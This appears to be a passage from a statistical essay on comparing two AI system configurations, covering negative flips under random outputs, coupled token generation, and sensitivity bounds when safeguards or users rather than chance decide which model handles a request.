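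A correlation can also fail to carry over between datasets because its possible range depends on the success rates. SPLADE, one of the neural retrievers, had a correlation of 0.58 with BM25 on FiQA, a set of financial questions. On HotpotQA, where both succeed far more often, 0.58 is almost the highest correlation possible, so using it there predicts less than one negative flip, but the actual number was 125. The odds ratio avoids this problem because it can take any positive value whatever the success rates. Using the FiQA odds ratio on HotpotQA predicts about 110 negative flips.

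No summary of the dependence can correct for a deployment that differs from the benchmark in what causes success or failure. Several differences could make the step fail:

- **The size of the change.** Small adjustments to BM25's settings lost only 20 to 23 of its 1,600 successes on Natural Questions, while the new retrievers lost 63 to 97. A correlation measured on a minor update would be too high for a major one.
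- **The definition of success.** On HotpotQA, the new retrievers lost about 2% of BM25's successes when one relevant passage was enough, but 12% to 17% when the results had to include every relevant passage.
- **The part of the system measured.** Irankhah and Arif gave the retrieved passages to a language model. Only 15% to 21% of the retrieval flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one, mostly because the model had already answered wrongly with BM25's passages.
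- **The mix of tasks.** A benchmark that combines very easy and very hard items produces a high correlation. A deployment with more uniform tasks would have a lower one.
- **New causes of failure.** A benchmark of exam questions contains no expired passwords or impatient users, and B's safeguards may never be triggered by it.

Random variation in the outputs can also lower the correlation, if the deployed system samples its answers and the benchmark runs did not.

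Instead of choosing a single value, the evaluator can work out which values would change the decision. Suppose an operator will accept B only if negative flips make up at most 5% of tasks. In the running example, meeting that limit requires a correlation of at least 0.49 or, equivalently, an odds ratio of at least 15. Only 5 of the 19 comparisons reached that correlation, and only 4 reached that odds ratio. To accept B, the operator would therefore need evidence that its outcomes are more strongly associated with A's than was the case in most of those comparisons.

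## Per-input differences when the output is random

The bounds and assumptions so far treat each potential outcome as fixed, so that a task either succeeds under A or fails. But most language models generate text partly at random. A task that succeeds under A might fail if A ran it again in the same situation, so some flips between A and B would also occur between two runs of A. An operator who accepts at most 5% negative flips needs to know how many of them come from the replacement and how many from chance.

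### Two kinds of difference

When the output is random, each input has a success probability under each configuration, p_A under A and p_B under B. The *distribution difference* is p_B − p_A, the change in that probability from A to B. The *realised difference* is Y(B) − Y(A), the difference between the outcomes of one run of B and one run of A.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the distribution difference is small but many results flip. On each of 100 true-or-false questions, one model has a 60% chance of answering correctly and another has a 61% chance, so the distribution difference is one percentage point on every question. Yet if each model answers once, independently, they will get different results on about 48 of the 100 questions, and about 23 of these will be negative flips. If each model instead answers many times and submits its most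 common answer, both get every question right, so no results flip.

### Chance and difficulty look alike in the log

Suppose a configuration succeeds on half of its tasks. Here are two possible explanations.

| | Every task succeeds half the time | Half the tasks always succeed, half always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with one run per task | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks whose result changes in an independent rerun | 50% | 0% |

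A log with one run per task looks the same in both cases, however many tasks it contains. Task features can sometimes tell the cases apart. If they predict every result, the case in the right-hand column must hold. If they predict nothing, either case is still possible, because the evaluator may have recorded the wrong features.

Medical statisticians have long known this problem. In *Individual response to treatment*, Senn (2004) imagines a trial in which 1,000 patients try a treatment once and 700 respond. This could mean that the treatment always works for 70% of patients, as many readers would conclude, or that it works 70% of the time for every patient. In a later lecture on headache trials, *Response quality and variation*, Senn (2017) notes that such studies cannot separate variation between headaches from variation between patients. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical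 benefits of treatments* describes the solution of giving each patient both the treatment and a placebo, repeatedly and in random order.

This is easier with a language model, which can answer a stored prompt a thousand times without remembering its earlier attempts. Wang used about 1,000 answers per question from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On this and other benchmarks, the questions' success probabilities roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's overall accuracy. This distribution is U-shaped, so most questions are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, with some in between. If u is a question's success probability, two independent runs give different results on a share of questions equal to

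E[2u(1 − u)] = p(1 − p)

That is exactly halfway between the two extremes in the table. For configuration A, which succeeds 80% of the time, it gives 16%, or 8% in each direction. An operator who rejects any replacement with more than 5% negative flips would therefore reject A as a replacement for itself.

The 16% may be too high for a strong model. Wang fits the distribution to answers pooled from several models of similar accuracy, so a question that one model always solves and another never solves appears to have a random outcome. Wang also finds that success probabilities lie closer to 0 and 1 in more accurate models.

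### Two unknowns behind one flip rate

The share of negative flips depends on two separate relationships between A and B:

N = a(1 − b) − Cov(p_A, p_B) − E[Cov(Y(A), Y(B) | input)]

The term a(1 − b) is the 12% that would result if the two outcomes were independent across the whole stream. Cov(p_A, p_B) is positive if the tasks that A is likely to complete are also the ones that B is likely to complete. The last term is positive if, on a single task, the random draws that make A succeed tend to go with draws that make B succeed. The correlation used earlier as a sensitivity parameter combines both relationships.

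Repeated runs of both configurations on the same inputs would reveal the covariance between the success probabilities, but not how the draws pair up, because no particular run of B belongs with a particular run of A unless the evaluator links them. Three versions of the running example show how much the pairing can matter.

| How the tasks behave | Tasks less likely to succeed under B | Negative flips, independent draws | Negative flips, draws paired to agree as often as possible |
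|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time under A and 85% under B | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Results never vary, and B breaks no tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Results never vary, and B breaks 15% of tasks | 15% | 15% | 15% |

All three would produce the same log. The earlier range of 0% to 15% for negative flips is still valid because it allows for every possible pairing of outcomes, including those that arise by chance.

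However, that range does not limit how many tasks become less reliable. Almost 95% of tasks could have a slightly lower success probability under B if B always completes the rest and A never does. A count of the tasks that got worse should therefore include only those whose success probability fell by some minimum amount. For example, at most 30% of tasks could lose 50 percentage points or more, because B would fail each of these at least half the time and it fails only 15% of runs overall.

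### Giving both configurations the same luck

An evaluator who controls the random draws can decide how they pair up. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, do this by using the same random numbers for both models. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. In coupled generation, each token is chosen as follows:

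1. Each model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and its own text so far.
2. The evaluator draws one random number for each token in the vocabulary from the *Gumbel distribution*. A computer can produce such a number as −log(−log V), where V is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Each model adds these numbers to the logarithms of its own probabilities and chooses the token with the highest total.
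4. Each model appends its chosen token to its text, and the process repeats with new shared numbers until the text ends.

Step 3 is called the *Gumbel-max* method. It selects each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it, so it changes how the two models' outputs are paired without changing how either model behaves on its own. Here is one draw for an agent that must approve, reject or escalate a refund.

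| Token | Shared number | Probability under A | Total under A | Probability under B | Total under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.10 | 50% | −0.59 | 60% | **−0.41** |
| Reject | 0.80 | 30% | **−0.40** | 25% | −0.59 |
| Escalate | −0.20 | 20% | −1.81 | 15% | −2.10 |

A rejects the refund and B approves it. The opposite can't happen when both use the same random numbers. If A chooses "approve", B does too, because B raises the probability of "approve" and lowers the others. In general, the choice can change from one token to another only if the ratio of the new token's probability to the old token's has increased, a property called *counterfactual stability*.

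When only two results are possible, the shared numbers act as a single threshold. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, give the resulting probabilities for a logged run of A:

- If A succeeded, B would have succeeded with probability min(p_A, p_B) / p_A.
- If A failed, B would have succeeded with probability max(0, p_B − p_A) / (1 − p_A).

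If a task's success probability is 80% under A and 85% under B, B would have completed it whenever A did, and in a quarter of the cases where A failed. These formulas treat success as the random choice. They are not exact for a long answer, where many different texts can count as a success and one changed token can alter everything after it.

### Fewer samples and different rankings

Sharing the random numbers between two models does not change the average difference between them, but it can make the estimate more precise, much as pairing inputs does. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using computer science questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Sharing the random numbers let them reach the same error with 40% fewer samples, and with up to 75% fewer for pairs of more similar models.

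Coupling also changes *win rates*, which measure how often a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge to compare six Llama models on 500 questions, including an 8-billion-parameter model and three compressed versions of it. With independent draws, the original 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version shared first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared draws, their win rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original alone came first. This may be partly because ties between the two models rose by 24%.

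Their theoretical example of three models, labelled X, Y and Z here, shows why the ranking can change. It gives each model's probability of producing the better of two possible answers to each of two prompts.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, independent draws | Win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Y | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
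| Z | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

X gives the better answer most often on average but comes last with independent draws. On the first prompt every model is close to 50%, so independent draws produce many wins by chance, which outweigh X's clear advantage on the second prompt. With shared draws, a model can win only on a prompt where its probability is higher. Ranking the models by wins minus losses would put X first with either kind of draw.

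### Where coupling stops working

Coupled generation requires the models to have the same vocabulary, because each random number belongs to a particular token. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting models with different vocabularies to work character by character, but this requires approximations that could change how the models compare. The evaluator also needs the next-token probabilities or control of the sampler, which companies often do not give to outsiders. When two models are very different, their results are almost uncorrelated even with shared random numbers, so coupling makes little difference. Coupling also does not control randomness outside the model, such as the random-number state of an agent's environment.

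The Gumbel method is one of many ways to pair the draws. For ordered results, such as grades of poor, fair and good, a single shared number that preserves the order may make more sense. In simulations where Sinnott and colleagues knew the true counterfactuals, using Gumbel noise for ordered results roughly tripled the error. Both methods fitted the observed data about equally well, and more data did not remove the error.

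*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives an example of how much the choice of pairing can matter. A patient, Alice, receives a dose of 4 and has a health score of 5. Her score at a dose of 6 would have been 6.9 if patients keep the same rank at every dose, but 12.6 if the ranks reverse.

### The counterfactual as a fresh draw

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that there is no need to choose a pairing. If a model's output is truly random, its actual answer to one prompt carries no information about what it would have answered to a different prompt. The counterfactual answer is a fresh draw from the distribution for the other prompt, which anyone with access to the model can get by running that prompt. Beckers calls this the *simple semantics*. The paper covers changes to the prompt and leaves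 changes to the model's parameters for future work, so it applies directly if B is A with a new prompt but would have to be extended to cover a new model.

Computers usually calculate their random numbers from a starting value, or *seed*, such as the time of day, so the numbers are not truly random. Taken literally, this means that what a model would have said to another prompt could depend on when it was run. Beckers argues that such details are irrelevant to what people mean when they ask what a model would have said, and that a model is meant to be interpreted as a random process.

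Treating the model as deterministic also leaves the counterfactual undetermined unless the analyst specifies how the hidden randomness works. In an example with two prompts and two answers, Beckers shows that the probability of a different answer could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the pairing of outcomes across the prompts is unknown. With other success probabilities, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds would give a narrower range.

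Beckers regards counterfactual stability as an optional bias towards answers close to the actual one. The bias is useful for comparing models with fewer samples, but unhelpful for explaining an answer by finding a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different answer. The Gumbel method also imposes more than stability requires. In an example with three possible outputs, fresh draws satisfy stability and give two of them probabilities of 40% and 60%, while the Gumbel method gives 35% and 65%.

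The simple semantics has an awkward consequence of its own. If the prompt stays the same, the counterfactual answer is the actual answer, but if the prompt gains a comma, the counterfactual answer is a fresh draw. Suppose every task succeeds half the time and the comma changes no probabilities. Adding the comma would still raise the flip rate from 0% to 50%, whereas with shared random numbers the rate would stay at 0%.

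The two views give very different results if every task succeeds 80% of the time under A and 85% under B.

| | Fresh draws | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 5 points | 5 points |
| Negative flips | 12% | 0% |
| Improvements | 17% | 5% |
| Flip rate | 29% | 5% |
| Flip rate if B were an exact copy of A | 32% | 0% |
| If B failed a refund, probability that A would have completed it | 80% | 0% |

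The two views give the same average difference and the same distribution difference for each task. They also give the same results for everything else when the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, is zero and each input has only one possible output. With only one run per task, neither view narrows the 0% to 15% range for negative flips, because the success probabilities of individual tasks are still unknown.

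The choice between these views matters for questions about the past, such as whether A would have completed the refund that B failed to complete. An operator planning for future tasks does not need to choose, because future runs will involve new random draws and the success probabilities describe what to expect from them.

### Comparing a flip rate with a baseline

With independent draws, the flip rate between A and B separates neatly into chance and change:

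flip rate = (R_A + R_B) / 2 + E[(p_B − p_A)²]

R_A is the flip rate between two runs of A, and R_B is the flip rate between two runs of B. The last term is the average squared distribution difference. It is zero only if every input has the same success probability under both configurations.

Suppose Wang's formula holds for the running example, so that reruns flip 16% of tasks under A and 12.75% under B. The baseline is then about 14.4%. If 18.4% of tasks flip between A and B, the excess is 4 percentage points, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 percentage points in a task's success probability (√0.04 = 0.2). Without the baseline, someone might attribute all of the flips to the replacement.

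The baseline can account for most of the flips. On MATH500, Wang finds that the standard error due to differences between questions is typically less than half the standard error due to random output. This implies that when two models have similar accuracy, at least four-fifths of the flips between them are the kind that reruns would produce.

The share of the variation due to chance depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, random output contributed more of the variation at a temperature of 0.8, and differences between questions contributed more at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore made the differences between models more repeatable without making them much rarer.

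Even a model that always chooses its most probable token needs a baseline, because the software that runs it can introduce small numerical differences. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four such models with identical settings on 6,596 versions of mathematics problems from GSM8K. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed, about equally in both directions. On 1,200 problems, this would produce roughly 7 to 14 negative flips. Sheng and Lu counted 31 when comparing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on GSM8K, so numerical differences could explain a sizeable part of them. If the rate is similar on MMLU-Pro, numerical differences could explain very few of the 365 negative flips there.

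### When any change to the prompt causes flips

A rerun is too weak a baseline when B differs from A in its prompt, because models often change their answers when the wording changes but the meaning does not. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Changing the gender flipped 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence, which changed a similar number of tokens, flipped 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The 14.9% figure is therefore not strong evidence of gender bias by itself. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference (p = 0.038).

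Two changes can flip answers at similar rates without flipping the same answers. By the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, anywhere from 0.8% to 14.9% of the smaller model's answers could have flipped with the change of gender but not with the paraphrase.

A fair baseline has to change about as much text as the edit under study, because the size of a neutral change affects how often the output flips. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased medical cases more heavily, raising the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%.

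They also compared answers to edited prompts with answers from repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, using four kinds of edit, two models and three questions about treatment. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than random sampling could explain. Only 2 of these 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the baseline too high and real effects harder to detect.

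A flip rate should therefore come with a baseline that matches the change under study. For a new model, the baseline should include reruns of both the old and the new configuration. For a new prompt, it should also include a neutral rewording of similar size. If live tasks can be run only once, the evaluator has to measure these baselines on stored prompts or in a sandbox, where the amount of randomness may differ from that on live tasks.

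A change can affect a model even when the flip rate stays close to its baseline. Yang and colleagues also asked Qwen3-32B whether the subjects of short biographies were professors or nurses. Changing the subject's gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. But the model's probabilities shifted consistently, and changing male to female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%. The model was usually so confident that this shift did not change its answer.

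## Inputs that were not assigned to configurations at random

The bounds so far start from the success rates of A and B across all inputs, which the evaluator can estimate when inputs are assigned at random. In deployment, a router, a safeguard or a user often chooses the configuration, and the reasons for the choice may also affect the outcome. The evaluator then does not know even the totals of the four-cell table.

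### A safeguard that chooses the model

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards. Only selected partners can use Mythos 5. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request for possible misuse. At launch, requests they flagged as related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to attempts to copy the model's abilities went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The later Fable 5.2 also sends many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models.

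A log of these requests would not allow a fair comparison of the two models, because the topic largely determines which one answers. Users' choices also affect which model answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the Opus model after a switch unless the user switches back, and users can turn automatic switching off. The classifiers also check files, search results and memory, so the same message can reach different models in different conversations.

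On a benchmark, an evaluator with access to every version can run the same tasks with and without the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) does this for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5, the version with the safeguards, scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. If the safeguards made no difference to the other trials, the whole 3.7-point loss came from the rerouted ones, whose average score fell by about 18 points. Across all tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points below Mythos 5. The classifiers may therefore have rerouted the tasks on which Mythos 5 had the largest lead. But the 18-point figure could easily be off by 10 points, and switching models mid-task may itself do some harm.

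Comparing results on different inputs can also understate the difference between configurations. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 took over, a difference of 5.2 points. But Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, so the difference on the same tasks was 7 points.

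### Bounds without any assumption about the choice

Suppose a router sends 70% of requests to configuration A, which succeeds on 90% of them, and 30% to configuration B, which succeeds on 70%. The operator is considering sending all requests to B. B's success rate is 20 points lower, but the router may have sent it harder requests.

Charles Manski's 1990 bounds allow the unseen outcomes to be anything. A's success rate on the requests that went to B could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and so could B's on the requests that went to A.

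| Configuration | Successes in the log, as a share of all requests | Requests it did not receive | Possible success rate on all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 × 90% = 63% | 30% | 63% to 93% |
| B | 0.3 × 70% = 21% | 70% | 21% to 91% |

The average effect of using B instead of A is therefore between 0.21 − 0.93 = −0.72 and 0.91 − 0.63 = 0.28.

This interval has a width of exactly 1 because every request has one missing outcome, and changing that outcome from failure to success moves the request's difference by 1. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation*, note that the width is the same for any outcome between 0 and 1 and that the interval always contains zero. The log alone therefore cannot show which configuration is better on average, however many requests it contains.

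By the same reasoning, a request can be a negative flip only if A ran and succeeded (63% of requests) or B ran and failed (9%), so negative flips make up between 0% and 72% of requests. Improvements make up between 0% and 28%. The average effect would be −0.72 if every possible negative flip were real and there were no improvements.

Evaluators sometimes publish one end of such a range without calling it a bound. Vals AI, a testing company, gave Fable 5 two scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science benchmark. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, and 55.6% when each blocked question counted as a failure. The 55.6% is the lower bound on what the underlying model would have scored, which applies if it would have got every blocked question wrong. The 37.6-point difference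 between the scores comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so at least 37.6% of the questions were blocked and the upper bound is at least 93.2%. Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test.

### Limiting how far the choice can depend on the outcome

Most routers do not sort requests as perversely as the extreme cases require. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, replaces "anything is possible" with a limit on the selection. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects*, state the limit in terms of the odds that an input with recorded features x goes to B:

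1/Γ ≤ (odds of B given x and the potential outcome) / (odds of B given x) ≤ Γ

The condition applies to each potential outcome separately. If Γ is 1, the choice does not depend on either potential outcome once the features are known, as under random assignment. In the example, the overall odds of B are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. With Γ = 2, knowing that A would fail on a request could raise those odds to as much as 0.86 or lower them to as little as 0.21. The chance that the router sends such a request to B would then be between 18% and 46%.

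Yin and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn this into a limit on the unseen outcomes. Whatever share of the requests that A received ended in a given outcome, the share among the requests that it did not receive can differ by at most a factor of Γ. With Γ = 2, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A failed on 10% of the requests it received, so it would fail on between 5% and 20% of those that went to B. It would succeed on 80% to 95% of them.
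2. B failed on 30% of the requests it received, so it would fail on between 15% and 60% of those that went to A. It would succeed on 40% to 85% of them.
3. A's success rate on all requests is 0.63 + 0.3 × (0.80 to 0.95), which is 0.87 to 0.915. B's is 0.21 + 0.7 × (0.40 to 0.85), which is 0.49 to 0.805.
4. The average effect is at least 0.49 − 0.915 = −0.425 and at most 0.805 − 0.87 = −0.065.

The factor of Γ also applies to successes. This makes no difference at Γ = 2, but at Γ = 3 it means B's success rate on A's requests cannot be below 70%/3, or about 23%.

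| Γ | Average effect of B over A | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 20% to 30% |
| 1.5 | −0.315 to −0.115 | 11.5% to 40.5% |
| 2 | −0.425 to −0.065 | 6.5% to 51% |
| 3 | −0.547 to 0 | 0% to 62.7% |
| 5 | −0.616 to 0.088 | 0% to 69.2% |
| No limit | −0.72 to 0.28 | 0% to 72% |

At Γ = 3 the interval reaches zero, so the evaluator can conclude that B is worse on average only by assuming that hidden reasons change the odds of assignment by less than a factor of three. The range for negative flips is 10 points wide even at Γ = 1, because Γ limits only the selection and not how the two outcomes vary together.

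### Judging a plausible value of Γ

The evaluator cannot determine Γ from the log, because Γ concerns outcomes that nobody observed. But the evaluator can measure how strongly the recorded features affect the choice of configuration, and compare values of Γ with the results. To do this, the evaluator hides one feature at a time, keeps the others, and calculates how much restoring the hidden feature changes the odds of assignment.

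Suppose that 20% of requests mention computer security and the router sends 60% of these to B, compared with 22.5% of the rest. The odds that a security request goes to B are 1.5, which is 3.5 times the overall odds of 0.43. Suppose also that half the requests are long and the router sends 35% of these to B, compared with 25% of the short ones. Length then matters much less, because knowing it changes the odds by a factor of at most 1.3.

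An unrecorded reason as strong as length would therefore give a Γ of about 1.3 and an average effect between −0.27 and −0.14. One as strong as the security topic could raise Γ to 3.5, and the evaluator could then no longer tell whether the average effect is positive or negative. A feature that strongly affects assignment does not always create this uncertainty, because it may have little to do with whether the configurations succeed. Once the evaluator has recorded the topic, they can calculate the bounds separately for security requests and for the others, and Γ then has to account only for the unrecorded reasons that remain within each group.

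This comparison is only a guide, because an unrecorded reason can be stronger than every recorded one. The strength of the unrecorded reasons depends mostly on who chooses the configuration and what they know. If a classifier chooses from the text alone and the operator stores its score, little about the choice goes unrecorded. A user, however, may know that the task is unusually difficult or that A has already failed on it twice. If users turn to B mainly after A has failed, a Γ of 2 is hard to defend.

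### When a type of input always goes to one configuration

An evaluator can be worse off with a fully recorded routing rule than with a partly hidden one. If every request with a classifier score above some threshold goes to B, there is no hidden selection, but the log has no examples of A handling such requests. Statisticians call this a lack of *overlap*. Yin and colleagues rule it out by assuming that every type of input has some minimum probability of going to each configuration.

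If a type of request always goes to one configuration, there is no overlap for that type. Its odds of going there are infinite, and they stay infinite when multiplied or divided by Γ. Its outcomes under the other configuration could again be anything. Suppose a third of the requests that went to B (10% of all requests) are of a type that always goes to B, and that B succeeds on 70% of this type too.

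| Requests | Contribution to the average effect, Γ = 2 |
|---|---|
| Went to A (70%) | −0.35 to −0.035 |
| Went to B but could have gone to A (20%) | −0.05 to −0.02 |
| Always go to B (10%) | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| All | −0.43 to 0.015 |

The interval now includes zero at Γ = 2, where the earlier calculation gave −0.425 to −0.065. An evaluator who overlooked the problem would report too confidently that B is worse. Even with Γ = 1 for all other requests, the interval would be 0.10 wide, which is the share of requests without overlap.

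ProgramBench is an example from Fable 5. In each task, an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled file, and such tasks fall into a category that the cybersecurity classifiers block. Anthropic gives no separate Fable 5 result for the benchmark. It ran Mythos 5 instead, which scored between 84% and 93%, but an outside evaluator without access to Mythos 5 could not do the same.

A change in the routing rule can create some overlap across time. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests. Many everyday health questions that used to go to a weaker model now reach Fable 5. Comparing answers from before and after the change is fair only if nothing else changed, but by then the weaker model for biology had also changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus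 5.

Changes in the rule also tend to affect some types of task far more than others. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after suspending access, a new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Mercor, which had tested the first release on its software benchmark APEX-SWE, then repeated the test. The score for diagnosing faults from system data fell from 69.7% to 50.3%, while the score for integration tasks fell from 61.3% to 59.3%. An evaluator who adjusted for "coding" as a single type would miss most of this difference.

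When no source of overlap exists, the evaluator can report the average effect for only the types of request that go to both configurations. This gives a narrower interval, but it doesn't bound the average effect across all requests, and the excluded requests may be the ones the safeguard is meant for.

### The Γ-value of a single input

Γ can also measure how firm a conclusion about one input is. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) builds a prediction interval for the difference on that input, widens it as Γ increases, and records the smallest Γ at which it includes zero, called the *Γ-value*. A conclusion with a Γ-value of 1.2 is fragile, while it would take very strong hidden selection to explain away one with a Γ-value of 4.

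In the earlier example of conformal prediction, B took 70 seconds on a task, and A's predicted range was 20 to 45 seconds. The evaluator extended that range at each end by 5 seconds, the 90th smallest of 99 calibration errors. The evaluator could do this because the inputs had been assigned at random.

Without random assignment, the runs that A received may not represent the tasks that went to B. If the chance of going to B does not otherwise depend on the features, each calibration run can represent between 1/Γ and Γ unseen runs. In the worst case, the runs with large errors get the most weight, so the evaluator has to use a larger error. At Γ = 2, this is the 98th smallest instead of the 90th. If that error is 18 seconds, the interval for A becomes 2 to 63 seconds, and B was still at least 7 seconds slower.

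Above Γ = 2.3, the evaluator has to use the largest of the 99 errors. If that error is 30 seconds, A could have taken up to 75 seconds, so B may not have been slower. The Γ-value of this task is therefore about 2.3. Above Γ = 3.3, 99 calibration runs are too few to give a finite interval.

Jin and colleagues apply the method to students who did or did not take part in a programme meant to change their attitude to learning. At a 90% level, 20% of the students had Γ-values above 1.05, and 7.2% had values above 2. Some students had values as high as 5, which Jin and colleagues see as strong evidence that those students benefited.

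The guarantee behind these numbers is that, if the true Γ is at most 2, the chance that a randomly chosen student does not benefit but has a Γ-value above 2 is at most 10%. Only 7.2% of students had values that high, so all of them could be false alarms without violating the guarantee. The 20% with values above 1.05 are more informative as a group, because at most half of them can be false alarms if the true Γ is at most 1.05. An operator who selects the logged requests with the highest Γ-values therefore needs a method that controls errors among the selected requests, which Jin and colleagues leave to a companion paper.

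### Combining an experiment with a log of choices

Selection is a problem when the log is the only source of data, but it can help an evaluator who also has a randomized experiment. Suppose the experiment again gives success rates of 80% for A and 85% for B. In a separate log of the same kind of tasks, users chose the configuration themselves. Half chose A and succeeded 95% of the time, and the other half chose B and succeeded 99%.

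Combining the two sources gives each configuration's success rate on the tasks for which users chose the other. B succeeds on 85% of all tasks and on 99% of the half for which users chose it, so it must succeed on 71% of the other half. The same calculation shows that A succeeds on 65% of the tasks for which users chose B.

| Users' choice | Success under A | Success under B | Negative flips within the group |
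|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 71% | 24% to 29% |
| B | 65% | 99% | 0% to 1% |

Averaging the two groups gives a range of 12% to 15% for negative flips, compared with 0% to 15% from the experiment alone. The users' choice works like any other feature fixed before the run, and it is very informative here because the users apparently knew which configuration suited their task.

Tian and Pearl's combined bounds give the same result in one formula. Write s for the overall success rate in the log, which is 97% here, and N for the share of negative flips:

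max(0, a − b, s − b, a − s) ≤ N

N ≤ min(a, 1 − b, P(A ran and succeeded) + P(B ran and failed), a − b + P(A ran and failed) + P(B ran and succeeded))

In the example, the lower bound is s − b = 0.97 − 0.85 = 0.12. Users who choose for themselves succeed 12 percentage points more often than they would with B alone, so at least 12% of tasks must succeed under A and fail under B. Users who choose badly can be just as informative. If their success rate were only 70%, the lower bound on negative flips from a − s would be 10% of tasks.

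The log adds nothing if the choices are unrelated to the outcomes, because it then amounts to a second experiment. The combined bounds hold even with unmeasured confounding, meaning hidden reasons that affect both the choice and the outcome. Without any recorded features, the log is useful only if there is such confounding. Polson and colleagues present the bounds as requiring no unmeasured confounding, and they leave out the last of the four upper limits.

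They require the experiment and the log to cover the same population of inputs. If only volunteers took part in the experiment, or if the log comes from a month with different tasks, the subtraction that gave 71% and 65% can produce meaningless numbers. A result below 0% or above 100% would prove that the populations differ, but they can also differ when the result is between 0% and 100%.

### Tasks that never reached the coin toss

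Random assignment makes a comparison fair only for the inputs included in it. Two trials by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, show that the choice of which inputs to include can be the main problem even when those inputs are assigned at random.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, and the developer then did it once and reported how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

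The 19% is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes tools from February to June 2025, chiefly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It also describes a particular set of tasks, on large, mature projects that the developers knew well. METR had asked for tasks of no more than two hours, and reviewing other people's code and discussing designs did not count. The trial compared allowing AI with banning it, and developers who were allowed AI could still choose not to use it. They used none on 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks in the recordings that METR checked.

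Times were longer with AI at nearly every point in the distribution, but this does not show how many tasks AI slowed down, because no developer did the same task both with and without AI.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, more than 800 tasks and newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that AI changed completion times by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). METR considers these estimates unreliable because the developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made developers more reluctant.

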